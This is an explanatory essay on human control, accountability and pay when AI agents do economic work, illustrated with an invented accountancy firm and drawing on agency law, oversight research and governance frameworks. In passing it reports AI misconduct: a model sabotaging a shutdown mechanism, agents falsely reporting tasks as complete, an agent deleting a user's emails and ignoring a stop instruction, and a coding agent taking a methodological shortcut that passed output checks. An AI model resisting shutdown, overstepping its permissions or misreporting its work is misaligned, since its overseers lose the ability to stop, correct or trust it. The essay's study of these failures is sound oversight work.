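# Human control, accountability and pay when AI agents do economic work

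## What changes when a task is given to an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from a person, makes its own plan and carries it out with tools such as a browser, email or a payment card. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The developer is the company that builds the agent, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to work. A business that uses an agent for its own affairs is both deployer and principal. Agents now screen job applicants, order supplies and write professional documents, and consumers can buy agents that shop with their cards. Economists and lawyers have long studied delegation, but they assumed the agent was a human who wants money, minds losing a job and can be summoned to court.

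In an invented case, a twelve-person accountancy firm gives an agent three tasks: shortlist 20 of the 400 people who applied for a job, buy office equipment, and draft a report that a client will buy for $2,000. The managing partner, who owns the firm, writes each instruction in a sentence or two. The office manager connects the agent to the firm's email, files and payment card. A senior accountant will sign the report before it goes out. Until now staff did all three tasks, and the partner had ordinary ways of keeping them honest and careful, only some of which work on software.

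### From a goal to a purchase

Kolt's law review article *Governing AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent as a language model surrounded by "scaffolding", the extra software that lets the model plan, store information and use tools. For example, when the model receives the partner's instruction to "replace the worn-out office equipment", it breaks the task into smaller jobs: finding out what the firm owns, comparing prices and placing orders. It then issues a command to a tool, such as one that opens the firm's inventory spreadsheet. The tool returns the contents as text, the model uses them to generate the next step, and the cycle repeats until the model reports that the work is complete. The scaffolding stores information from earlier steps that later ones will need. No one at the firm wrote the list of smaller jobs or needs to see it.

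Plenty of software does some of this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 products on the market at the end of 2025, counts a system as an agent only if it works with little supervision, pursues a high-level goal through at least three tool calls of its own, changes things outside the conversation, and copes with under-specified instructions. The last condition matters a lot in the firm's case, because the partner didn't mention a budget, second-hand goods or whether a wobbly desk counts as worn out, and the agent will decide all of that.

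Someone who writes a spreadsheet filter to remove every applicant without an accounting qualification from a pool of 400 has made all 400 decisions in advance. Any fault lies in the written rule, which anyone who doubts the result can read and run again. An AI agent told to "find the 20 strongest applicants" has to decide what counts as strong. It may favour experience at large firms or fluent cover letters, even though nobody wrote a rule saying so. If that preference leads to bad choices, people will find out only after the agent has run, if at all.

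*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), a working paper by a computer scientist and a philosopher, treats agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions. A motion-sensitive light switch has a fixed set of responses and hardly any agency. A driverless taxi has much more, because the rider names a destination and the taxi works out how to get there. It would be useless if the rider had to specify every turn. Chai and Railton point out that this freedom also reduces human control. A firm that wanted to keep full control would have to write out every step, which would leave little reason to delegate the task.

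Human agents need discretion too, and the law has long dealt with it. Kolt draws on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of American common law, under which an agent must reasonably infer what the principal wants and must sometimes ask. He also cites the legal scholar Tamar Frankel's point that the power a principal hands over is always wider than its purpose, just as an agent given the firm's payment card to buy desks and chairs could use it to buy nearly anything.

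### Different aims, hidden information, hidden action

When someone delegates a task, the agent's aims may differ from their own, which economists call the principal-agent problem. A human buyer, for example, might prefer the supplier who provides the better lunch. An AI agent has no such personal interest, but its aims can still differ from those of the person it works for, because no one can write an objective down completely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent told to "resolve tickets quickly", which closes customers' complaints without resolving them. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares the objective that a designer sets for an AI system with a contract, which can never cover every contingency. It adds a problem specific to machine learning, which is that developers train these systems rather than programming them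 line by line, so "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". An agent may also serve its developer's commercial interests over its user's, for instance by favouring one marketplace.

The firm also faces a problem of hidden information. Before it hands over a task, it does not know whether a general-purpose agent can tell a good accountant's CV from a well-written one. Employers face a similar problem, which economists call adverse selection, when they choose among candidates who know their own abilities better than the employer does. Once the work begins, the agent reads pages that the partner never sees. If a vendor describes reconditioned monitors as "like new", the agent may act on a claim that the partner would have rejected.

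Another issue is hidden action. The partner sees forty orders on the card statement (the number comes from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*) but not the comparisons that led to them. A human buyer may slack off when no one can see the work, which economists call moral hazard. The main problem with software is that the partner can't tell from the statement whether a purchase was well chosen or just lucky.

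*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) uses the term agency loss for the difference between the outcome the principal wanted and the one the agent delivered. In Michael Jensen and William Meckling's classic 1976 account, that loss is one of three agency costs, along with what the principal spends on monitoring and what the agent spends on "bonding", or giving assurances of good conduct. The three trade off against each other. Suppose, with invented figures, that checking an order takes six minutes of staff time worth $100 an hour, and that one order in twenty is a mistake that costs $150 to undo. Checking all forty orders costs $400 and saves at most $300, so it is cheaper to let them all through unless one of the mistakes is much more expensive, such as an order for a $6,000 printer.

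### Which remedies work on software

Economists usually address a difference in aims by paying the agent for results. This assumes that the agent wants something for itself, and Kolt doubts that the assumption fits AI agents. He also argues that the problem with these agents is often a lack of competence, which a bonus would not fix. Developers could perhaps make an agent care about money, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver on the irony that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control.

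*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models perform better when their instructions promise payment. It gave 23 models eight short tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting zeros in a grid and solving small sudokus, with 20 runs of each task. One set of instructions said there was no payment, and another promised $0.50 for each correct answer. The models got 68.1% right without the promise and 68.6% with it, a difference well within chance. When the instructions also told the model that it was a human participant, both figures were 68.6%. No money was actually paid, and these tasks are very different from a month of purchasing work, but the result gives no reason to think that promising an agent payment would improve its work.

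Belotti and colleagues explain this by saying that a model cannot withhold effort, since each query triggers a fixed computation regardless of any pay mentioned in the prompt. That seems too strong. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), a promise of money made one small model, Mistral 7B, write slightly shorter answers, and a threat of losing money made it write longer ones. The wording therefore changed how much work the model did, at least as measured by length. But the promise did not improve the work. The model rated its own motivation higher beforehand (85 against 81) and then scored slightly lower (5.01 against 5.11).

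*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), a set of tests on leading models, found that incentives had an effect when they altered the rewards of the task itself, for example by subtracting an expected penalty from the score in a bargaining game. Incentives that merely restated a goal in words had almost no effect. The paper recommends changing the reward signal or the structure of the task. An accountancy firm cannot retrain a model, but it can change the task, for instance by giving the agent a list of approved suppliers and a card that works only with them.

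Reputation works a little better than pay as an incentive, though it affects the developer rather than the agent. A bad reference follows a human buyer because other people can tell who the buyer is. Hadfield and Koh note that agents do not yet have an equivalent system of identities, registration and past records, and they warn that agents might be able to erase or falsify such records. Staufer and colleagues found that only 7 of the 30 agents they studied published stable identifiers that a website could verify, while 6 presented themselves as ordinary browser traffic. A supplier with a grievance may therefore not know which agent placed the order. The agent would not mind a bad reputation, but its developer would, and this can still improve the next version.

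Dismissing an AI agent can stop it from doing more damage, though there are exceptions. Four of the 30 agents in the index ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them, and Hadfield and Koh cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. The threat of dismissal does not deter an agent. A firm that replaces one agent with a rival product may also well get the same model under another name, because nearly all the agents in the index ran on models from three families.

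Monitoring carries over best, and it improves in one respect because an agent can log every page it opens and every button it presses, which no employee would tolerate. Whether the buyer can see the log depends on the product. Ten of the 30 agents showed detailed records of their actions and reasoning, six showed a summary of the reasoning, and 12 offered no monitoring of use or only a notice on reaching a usage limit. Kolt adds that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. And if the senior accountant has to redo the client's report to check it, the firm has saved nothing. Having a second agent monitor the first is cheaper, but the second can fail in the same ways.

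Hadfield and Koh are more hopeful about shirking. Most people dislike work, but they suggest that designers could build agents that do not, which would end shirking and make monitoring unnecessary. An end to shirking is plausible, but it would not remove the need for monitoring. A tireless agent that misread "worn out" could still replace every chair in the building, and Hadfield and Koh themselves warn that nobody can be sure what these systems optimise.

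The last remedy is the legal duty of loyalty. A human agent may not profit from the principal's transactions, help the other side, compete with the principal or misuse the principal's confidences. The duty would suit software agents well because it saves the principal from having to list every form of betrayal in advance, but software cannot owe it. According to the *Restatement*, computer programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt takes this to be the prevailing view, although some scholars disagree. He uses agency law to suggest what designers and regulators should aim for, and concedes that turning loyalty into a working specification is, on some level, the whole unsolved problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. To show how far off that is, he gives the example of a buyer's agent that may negotiate with a seller's agent built and run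 by the same company, an arrangement that would at least call for disclosure if the agent were a human broker.

### Four questions about one report

Suppose the agent drafts the client's report and treats a fleet of leased vans as the client's property. The senior accountant reads the draft, misses the error and signs. The client relies on the figures and loses $30,000. The question of who was responsible combines at least four separate questions.

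*Who decided?* is a question about control. No person chose to count the vans as assets. The office manager made the nearest human decision by connecting the agent to the client's files and leaving out the folder with the leases. The developer also shaped the outcome, through training that the firm cannot inspect. Staufer and colleagues describe agents that businesses configure on a supplier's platform as joint products, in which neither party fully controls or can see what the other contributed. Meaningful human control requires that a system respond to the relevant human reasons and that its actions trace back to a person who understands it. Whether anyone had that control here is harder to establish than who last changed the settings.

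*Who must explain?* Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and bear its consequences, which may be an angry client or a damaged career rather than a bill. Here it falls on the senior accountant, who signed. Signing does not mean the accountant made the choice about the vans.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone for a loss or to pay a penalty. In this version of the example, the firm's insurer pays the $30,000, but a court or a contract might require someone else to pay, perhaps the developer.

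*Who is paid?* The managing partner keeps the $2,000 fee, minus what the developer charges for the agent. The junior employee who would previously have drafted the report gets none of the fee.

The office manager made the decision that led most directly to the loss, the senior accountant has to explain it, the insurer covers the loss, and the partner and the developer have the money. None of this is improper in itself. Employers routinely answer for their staff's mistakes, and insurance exists to move losses away from the people who caused them. But it is a mistake to infer the answer to one of these questions from the answer to another, such as who is liable from who had control. If liability followed control, a firm could escape it by controlling its agents as little as possible. Oliver finds this incentive in the ordinary rules of agency, and Kolt wants to avoid it. Kolt would look instead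 at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it.

Hadfield and Koh consider registering every agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for everything it does, but they note that few legal systems hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor prevent. Their alternative is to let agents hold assets and be sued in their own names, as corporations can. The client could then sue the agent, but this leaves open who would put up the money.

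How much the answers differ depends a good deal on how much discretion the firm gave the agent. If the office manager had told the agent to order six chairs of a named model from a named shop, the manager would have made the decision and could explain it in a sentence. The agent had far more discretion over the shortlist, and the people with most reason to ask for an explanation are the 380 rejected applicants, who did not choose the agent and have no contract with anyone who did.

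## How to judge whether a person is in control

If a rejected applicant asks whether a human made the decision, the firm will probably say yes, because the managing partner looked through the agent's 20 names before inviting anyone to interview. That review is weak evidence of control. The European Union's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), warns that adding a human to an automated decision does not ensure a better outcome and should not be used to deflect accountability for it. A useful standard has to distinguish someone who controls an agent from someone who is merely present while it works. The main philosophical attempt at such a standard comes from a debate about weapons.

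### Tracking and tracing

During the 2010s many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, but they had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed one, which they hoped would also cover civilian machines such as self-driving cars. They argue that a person can be present, or help cause the outcome, without having meaningful control. Someone who is present may only press a button whenever a light comes on, and someone who sets a machine going may have no idea what it can do.

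Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judge control by adapting a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold people responsible for an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic may see every reason to go out and help someone in the street and still be unable to do it, so the process does not respond to reasons. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but the reasons are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process by which people act and apply both requirements to people and machine together.

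The first requirement becomes *tracking*, which means the system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Testing for this means asking how the system would behave if the circumstances were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and got new pictures right every time. It was detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf, but testing it on similar photographs would not have revealed this.

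The second requirement becomes *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that other people may rightly hold them to account for those effects. This person need not be present when the harm happens. A drunk driver cannot control the car, but the accident traces back to an earlier, sober decision to drink before driving.

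A system can meet either condition without the other. Suppose the firm's agent draws up a good shortlist, and would have chosen differently if the applicants' abilities had been different. The developer's engineers know the agent's weak spots, none of which matters for these 400 people, but they assume that hiring decisions are the customer's responsibility. The partner accepts that responsibility but wrongly believes that the agent reads a CV as an experienced recruiter would. The shortlist meets the tracking condition. It fails the tracing condition because nobody understands both the agent's limits and their own responsibility for its decisions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who are responsible for its use.

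Suppose the office manager has tested a screening tool and found that it ranks CVs mainly by layout. The manager knows that rejected applicants would have a fair complaint, but uses the tool anyway because the deadline is tomorrow. Tracing succeeds because the applicants know whom to blame, but tracking fails because the manager's reasons for wanting a good accountant have little effect on who gets through.

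Meeting both conditions does not make a system good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war, uses it for an unlawful attack and gets the result she wanted. In their view, she had meaningful human control throughout. People can also keep control from a distance, without approving each step. They can sometimes gain control by changing the surroundings instead of the machine, for example by giving automated cars their own lanes if the cars cannot deal safely with cyclists.

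### Whose reasons, and how much response

The definition requires the reasons to be human but does not specify whose. At the firm, the partner wants someone who can start within a fortnight, clients want someone who makes few mistakes, and an applicant returning from parental leave wants the agent to ignore a two-year gap in her CV. No shortlist will satisfy all of them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the definition may still disagree about whether a system meets it, because deciding which reasons are relevant is itself a moral question. The definition therefore gives the partner little guidance.

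Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, distinguishes the reasons that move people from the reasons that really count in favour of an action. Someone who takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain is moved by a reason, but if the day stays dry, she had no good reason to take it. Veluwenkamp argues that systems should track good reasons, because the theories of responsibility behind the account concern the ability to respond to good reasons. A drug addict, for example, acts on a powerful desire but lacks the ability to act on the good reasons to stop.

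On this reading, a partner's fondness for graduates of one university doesn't count, however faithfully the agent follows it. The commander's weapon also fails the tracking condition, because there was no good reason for the attack. This is an odd result for a test of control, since the commander got exactly what she ordered. Veluwenkamp's version is still more useful to a firm that wants to know whether it has handed over its hiring well, because the firm should be asking about good reasons.

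Veluwenkamp points out that this has a drawback. Many moral theories hold that good reasons are the same for everyone. A system that always minimised casualties would be tracking a reason that belongs to the operator, the designer and everybody else, so tracking could not show who was responsible for a death. Veluwenkamp's preferred solution is to use tracing to identify who is responsible. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, tie reasons to roles instead. A supervisor has a duty to her students whether or not she feels like meeting them. Similarly, the firm owes applicants fair consideration because it is an employer, so the returning parent's interest belongs among the firm's own reasons.

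Roles help to settle whose reasons count, but the firm still decides how much weight to give the applicant's reasons against the client's. Baum and colleagues concede that people affected by an agent need recognised standing and resources to challenge it, which no design can provide.

Control seems to come in degrees, but the phrase "under meaningful human control" suggests a yes or a no. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deal with this by using a threshold that varies with the setting. They would expect a care robot to respond more reliably to a person's distress than a robot in a shop. In the firm's case, suppose the agent departs from what the partner would want, on reflection, one time in twenty. Over forty equipment orders, that means two odd purchases, which the firm can send back. Over 400 applicants, it means 20 people in the wrong pile, as many as there are places on the shortlist.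 The same rate could leave the partner with enough control over purchases but too little over hiring. The partner should choose the threshold before seeing the results, when there is less temptation to set it to match them.

### Control gaps

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted human control partly so that someone would be responsible for any harm. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that the problem is a lack of control, not the lack of blame usually called the responsibility gap. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) say a control gap exists when an agent's actual control over what it does is weaker than the moral control it ought to have or at least imitate. By moral control they mean the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. Software only needs to behave as if it had this ability.

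They compare a drunk driver with a sober one who crashes because the sun was in her eyes. Both may do terrible harm, but only the drunk driver exposed other people to a morally unacceptable risk, which is the mark of a control gap. The gap exists even if the drunk driver gets home safely, so a firm can look for one before anyone is hurt. The idea also explains why finding a culprit does not solve the problem. After the error about the leased vans, the client can name the senior accountant who signed the report, but the agent still has no access to the folder with the leases.

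Veluwenkamp and Hindriks place the duty to close such gaps on the people who make an agent's work possible, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. They describe four ways to do this. One is to turn the agent into a real moral agent, which an accountancy firm cannot arrange. Another is to give its operators meaningful human control. The other two reduce the danger without changing the agent's abilities, through technical barriers or rules about where and how people may use it. For example, a card with a $500 limit would close much of the gap in the firm's buying, even if nobody there understood the agent any better.

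Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2024), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, object that on this view a machine becomes acceptable as soon as it makes fewer mistakes than people. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that the standard for machines may be higher, because we forgive some human failings that we need not forgive in a product. This answers the objection, but their view then depends heavily on the level of acceptable risk, which they give no way to calculate. They also come close to treating control and safety as the same thing. The commander's weapon poses an unacceptable risk, so by their definition it has a control gap, even though it did what she wanted. The $500 card is the reverse case, in which the risk falls but no one's understanding improves. A firm is better off asking separately whether the risk is acceptable and whether anyone is in control.

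### Setting the terms in advance

Most rules on human oversight rely on a person being able to step in at identifiable moments. Baum and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for agents that take many small actions. In their example, an agent handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she approves every reply, she gains little from using the agent. If she only checks the overall pattern occasionally, she will notice some harms after they have happened. Over one week the agent declines several meetings, each for a sensible reason such as a full diary. Most of the people it turns away are students, because students tend to ask at short notice. She cares a great deal about supervising students and would never have chosen this pattern, but no single refusal would have looked wrong to her.

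Baum and colleagues call their remedy anticipatory oversight. Before the agent starts, its principal writes a "normative agenda" that covers the purposes of the work, the limits on what the agent may do, the considerations it should weigh when no rule applies, and the conditions under which it must hand a matter back to a person. For the firm's equipment, the principal might write that the agent should have a desk ready for the new employee, use only approved suppliers, prefer repair to replacement, and ask about anything over $500. The agenda is wider than an ordinary mandate because it includes the reasons behind the rules. The principal later reads the record of what the agent did and revises the agenda to cover what it left out, as the research leader would by adding a mention of students.

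Whether a person is in control depends on the software as well as the principal. The agent has to accept reasons with exceptions, the person who wrote the agenda has to be able to read the agent's record, and revisions have to take effect promptly. Baum and colleagues cite a live test of deployed agents in which some reported a task as complete when the underlying system showed that it was not. They conclude that if the available technology cannot meet these requirements for a high-risk use, deployment should wait.

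Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, sets a stricter standard for hiring. It holds that when managers and psychologists help design the models that score applicants for "fit", this alone is not meaningful human involvement in the scores. Design happens long before any decision about a particular person and cannot change that person's result. Anticipatory oversight partly addresses this, because it includes handing difficult cases to a person while the agent is working. But an applicant whose case doesn't trigger a handover gets a decision that nobody at the firm has considered. A good agenda gives the partner control over the kind of shortlist the agent produces, but much less over the result for any one applicant.

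Baum and colleagues also admit that a written agenda and a schedule of inspections can produce paperwork that suggests control where there is none. They developed their account for a single human principal, so it is already hard to apply to the accountancy firm, where the partner writes the instructions, the office manager sets the permissions and the senior accountant signs the result.

### Four things an overseer needs

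Philosophical conditions are hard to apply in everyday work. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research organisation Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh offer something closer to a practical test. When OpenAI launched its ChatGPT agent in 2025, it assured users that "you're always in control" because the agent asks permission before consequential actions and the user can stop it at any time. Passi and Singh reply that a pause button doesn't help someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it.

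Effective oversight, in their account, has four components. Knowledge means having a realistic picture of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail. Observation means seeing and interpreting its steps, assumptions and sources as well as its final output. Control means directing the work, for instance by limiting the agent's data and tools or forbidding certain actions. Timely intervention means pausing, correcting or undoing the work before errors build up, and it depends on the other three. Passi and Singh found that developers mostly provide ways to intervene, along with some control, because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

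Passi and Singh's knowledge component matches half of the tracing condition. Their four components leave out the other half, a person's awareness that others may hold them to account, and a firm should add it. Passi and Singh add an emphasis on time to the philosophers' account.

Their evidence comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where a team was testing how well coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex perform ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those across the group. Its figures fell within the permitted margin, so it would have passed on its output alone. When the team audited the run, they found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at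 close to the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". As with the wolves and the snow, the team caught the problem only by reading the record of the work.

Such reading can be slow. Passi and Singh describe a separate study in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to find the westernmost and easternmost American cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and a user who wanted to check the answer would have had to read 7,230 words.

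Live monitoring has the same problem, with less time to solve it. The lead researcher showed Passi and Singh a shortcut he used when an agent had to label each moment of a fly's walk by whether a leg was on the ground or swinging. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so he plotted the positions of two leg tips. If the lines did not rise and fall in opposition, he knew that something had already gone wrong. A senior accountant could do something similar by comparing the number of vehicles in the draft report with the number on last year's balance sheet. The shortcut misses some errors. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them carelessly can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the plot will still look plausible.

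The team disagreed about how much to tell the agent in advance. Short instructions left the agent to choose a method, which exposed its mistaken assumptions. Detailed instructions supplied so much of the method that the team's supervisor feared they would "smuggle a solution" into the test. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short version, but the detailed version cost more to run. Someone delegating real work isn't testing the agent, so they can give it as much help as possible, though longer instructions take more time to write.

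This evidence comes from one laboratory, whose team ran prepared tasks and studied the outputs and logs afterwards instead of watching the agents continuously. It therefore shows what an expert would look for, but not whether the expert would spot a fault in time while an agent was running. The researchers' main job was also to look for faults, and they could compare the agent's figures with a known answer, whereas a busy partner has no correct shortlist to compare with. If the agent is usually right, the partner may also develop automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation without enough checking. The cases do not show how often such failures occur, or how much the four components reduce them.

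### Real and nominal control at the firm

The answers to five questions would show the firm where its control is real.

1. *Would the result change if the facts that matter changed?* The partner can delete the accountancy qualification from a strong CV and run the shortlist again, then restore it and change only the layout. The senior accountant can give the agent the van leases and see whether the client's total assets fall.

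2. *Does one person know how the agent fails and also expect to answer for it?* For the report, the office manager knows which folders the agent can open and the senior accountant expects to answer for the figures. A list of those folders, attached to the draft, would bring the two together.

3. *Can that person see how the result came about, in the time available?* For equipment, one line per order with the price and the next-best option would do. Each figure in the report should lead back to its source document. Nobody will read 380 explanations of rejections, but the partner could read 30 chosen at random.

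4. *What can the agent not do, whatever it decides?* A spending limit and a list of suppliers contain the damage from bad purchases. An agent that can rank applicants but cannot send email is unable to reject anyone by itself.

5. *Can the person stop the work while stopping still helps, and do they have the authority to?* The firm can return a chair after it arrives. It has to catch a bad shortlist before the rejections go out, and a bad report before it reaches the client. If the senior accountant cannot miss the client's deadline without the partner's permission, the signature gives only nominal control, and the accountant is at risk of becoming a moral crumple zone, the person who takes the blame for a system they could barely influence.

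## Setting an agent's limits and deciding when to check it

An agent's mandate is the task its principal has given it and what it may do, spend or sign to complete that task. The accountancy partner's short instructions leave most of this open, so someone has to fill in the rest before the agent starts and decide which of its actions a person should check. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which is guidance rather than law and includes cases from companies that already run agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind, lists the features of a task that should determine how closely anyone supervises it.

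### From the instruction to the spot check

The firm first writes down what the agent is for and what it must not do. Prohibitions matter because an agent usually looks for a way around obstacles. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that this is often welcome but feels like overreach when the user was objecting to the whole idea rather than to one permission. If the office manager turns down a $900 chair, the agent may find the same chair in another shop, but a rule of "no chair over $300" would prevent that. The firm also needs a way to test whether the agent has met its goal. Tomašev and colleagues propose splitting a task until someone can verify each piece. For the client's report, the agent could have started by listing every asset beside the document that proves ownership, and the leased vans would probably have stood out.

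Limits on an agent's access and spending should hold even if the agent ignores its instructions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. IMDA therefore prefers controls that the software enforces, such as withholding a tool, to instructions in the prompt. It also recommends "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the tools and data that its task requires. A spending cap also limits the loss from mistakes that nobody anticipated.

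In INTHEBLACK, the magazine of the professional body CPA Australia, the business professor David Lee Kuo Chuen adds that a finance agent should have a named human sponsor, an expiry date and a means of revoking its authority. An agent that finished buying desks in March, for example, doesn't need a payment card in June. But tight limits can also cause errors, as the missing folder of leases did with the vans, so the firm has to ask what information the agent needs as well as what damage it could do.

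The firm then sorts the agent's actions by stakes and reversibility. It sorts individual actions instead of whole tasks because a single task, such as buying a desk, can include both harmless browsing and a payment. Tomašev and colleagues define *criticality* as how bad a failure would be, *reversibility* as how far the effects can be undone, and *verifiability* as how easily someone can tell whether the result is right. They also consider how uncertain the outcome is and how subjective success is.

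IMDA describes how Dayos, a Singapore automation company, did this for its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether human review was realistic. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. IMDA reports savings on software licences but no error rates, so the case is better evidence that a company can sort requests this way than that Dayos sorted them correctly.

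The accountancy firm might sort its own actions as follows.

| Action | If it goes wrong | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing prices on supplier websites | The agent wastes some time | No approval; keep the log |
| Ordering up to $500 from an approved supplier | The firm returns the item | No approval; review a sample |
| Ordering above $500 | A return may be expensive or impossible | Office manager approves |
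| Rejecting an applicant | The applicant loses a chance at the job | Agent ranks; partner decides |
| Sending the client's report | The client relies on wrong figures | Agent drafts; senior accountant checks, signs and sends |

At an approval step, the agent must wait for a person's consent. IMDA suggests one before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and before unusual ones, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. It recommends that the request be short and clear about the risk. A yes or no is enough for opening a database, but someone reviewing a plan should be able to edit it. A high-risk approval can require a written reason.

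The firm keeps a record of the agent's actions, sources and approvals that no one can delete. It needs this record to explain a bad report to the client, and later reviewers need it to check what happened. The firm also names the person who can stop the agent, and a deputy for when that person is on holiday. If an approver can't be reached, IMDA's default is to refuse the request. This is sensible for payments, although a missed message can then delay a delivery.

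Finally, someone reviews a random sample of what the agent did without approval, as Dayos does every two weeks. The sample has to be random because the agent may be wrong about which of its actions are doubtful. Bryan Sng, who co-founded an accounting-agent company, recommends in INTHEBLACK that firms compare the output with an independent source, such as a bank statement, and loosen oversight only when there is evidence that the agent is reliable, "not just because three months have passed". That evidence takes a while to build up, because even if forty orders contain no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 7% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

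### When a check pays

The procedure leaves open how many approval steps to have. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *d* the chance that a reviewer catches the error, *L* the loss that catching it avoids, and *c* the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, the error gets through only if the reviewer misses it, so the expected loss falls to *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, but the firm pays *c*. The check therefore pays when

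*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose that 2% of the agent's orders are wrong, the office manager catches 60% of the wrong ones, a mistake costs $500 and a check costs $5. Checking an order then saves 0.02 × 0.60 × $500 = $6 on average, which is $1 more than the check costs. If the manager gets tired and catches only 30%, the check saves $3, which is less than it costs. The break-even catch rate is 50%. The earlier calculation for the firm's forty orders overstated the value of checking because it assumed that the checker catches every mistake.

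The features that Tomašev and colleagues list fit into this rule. Uncertainty raises *p*, and criticality raises *L*. Work that is hard to verify lowers *d* or raises *c*, often both. Reversibility lowers *L*, because *L* is only the loss that the check avoids, not the whole damage. If the firm can send back a wrong chair for $40, then *L* is about $40, and approving the order beforehand saves 48 cents. The cost *c* should include any delay while the agent waits. A reviewer may also refuse good orders. If that happens to 1% of them and costs $50 each time, it takes another 49 cents off the $1 gain.

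Tomašev and colleagues warn that for short, predictable, low-stakes jobs, the overhead of contracts and verification may exceed the value of the task. An order for a box of printer paper, for example, doesn't need a mandate.

### What the rule leaves out

Rare, large losses are hard to put into the formula. Suppose an agent has a 1-in-10,000 chance of emailing a client's payroll file to a stranger, at a cost of $400,000. With *d* at 60%, a check is worth $24, which is enough to justify it under the rule. But a firm that has never had such an error will probably enter zero for *p*, and then no check looks worth its cost. The rule also treats a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $400,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of $40, which is wrong for a firm with $100,000 in the bank. Even with the check, 40% of such errors get through. Removing the agent's ability to send email is safer and probably cheaper.

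A firm that counts only its own losses ignores harm to other people. Wrongly rejecting a job applicant costs the firm almost nothing, since it will hire someone else, but the applicant may lose a year's salary. With *L* near zero, reviewing rejections never pays. The firm should include the applicant's loss in *L*. Even then, it has some duties, such as the duty not to discriminate, that it may not trade against staff time.

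The rule also applies to one check at a time, but each check leaves less attention for the next. Suppose the agent takes forty actions in a day, each with a 2% chance of error. An error would cost $5,000 in ten of them and $500 in the other thirty. If the office manager checks only the ten and catches 60% of the errors, the checks save $600 on average and cost $50. If checking all forty lowers the catch rate to 30%, they save $390 and cost $200. The net gain falls from $550 to $190, even though each of the thirty extra checks would have passed the test on its own.

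*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this effect with 125 actions by a coding agent, most of them deliberately hard to classify. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a fixed number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. When that number was 25, the safest policy sent 64% of the actions for approval and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action for approval let 57% through. Turan says these results follow from the assumed fatigue curve and are not a finding about people. The simulation shows that requiring more approvals can make a system less safe, but a firm would need real data to know when that happens.

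### Automation bias and approval fatigue

The value of *d* depends on automation bias and approval fatigue. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias leads people to overlook problems that a system fails to flag and to follow its wrong advice. Approval fatigue is the loss of care that comes from answering too many requests, and it can affect even someone who doesn't trust the agent at all.

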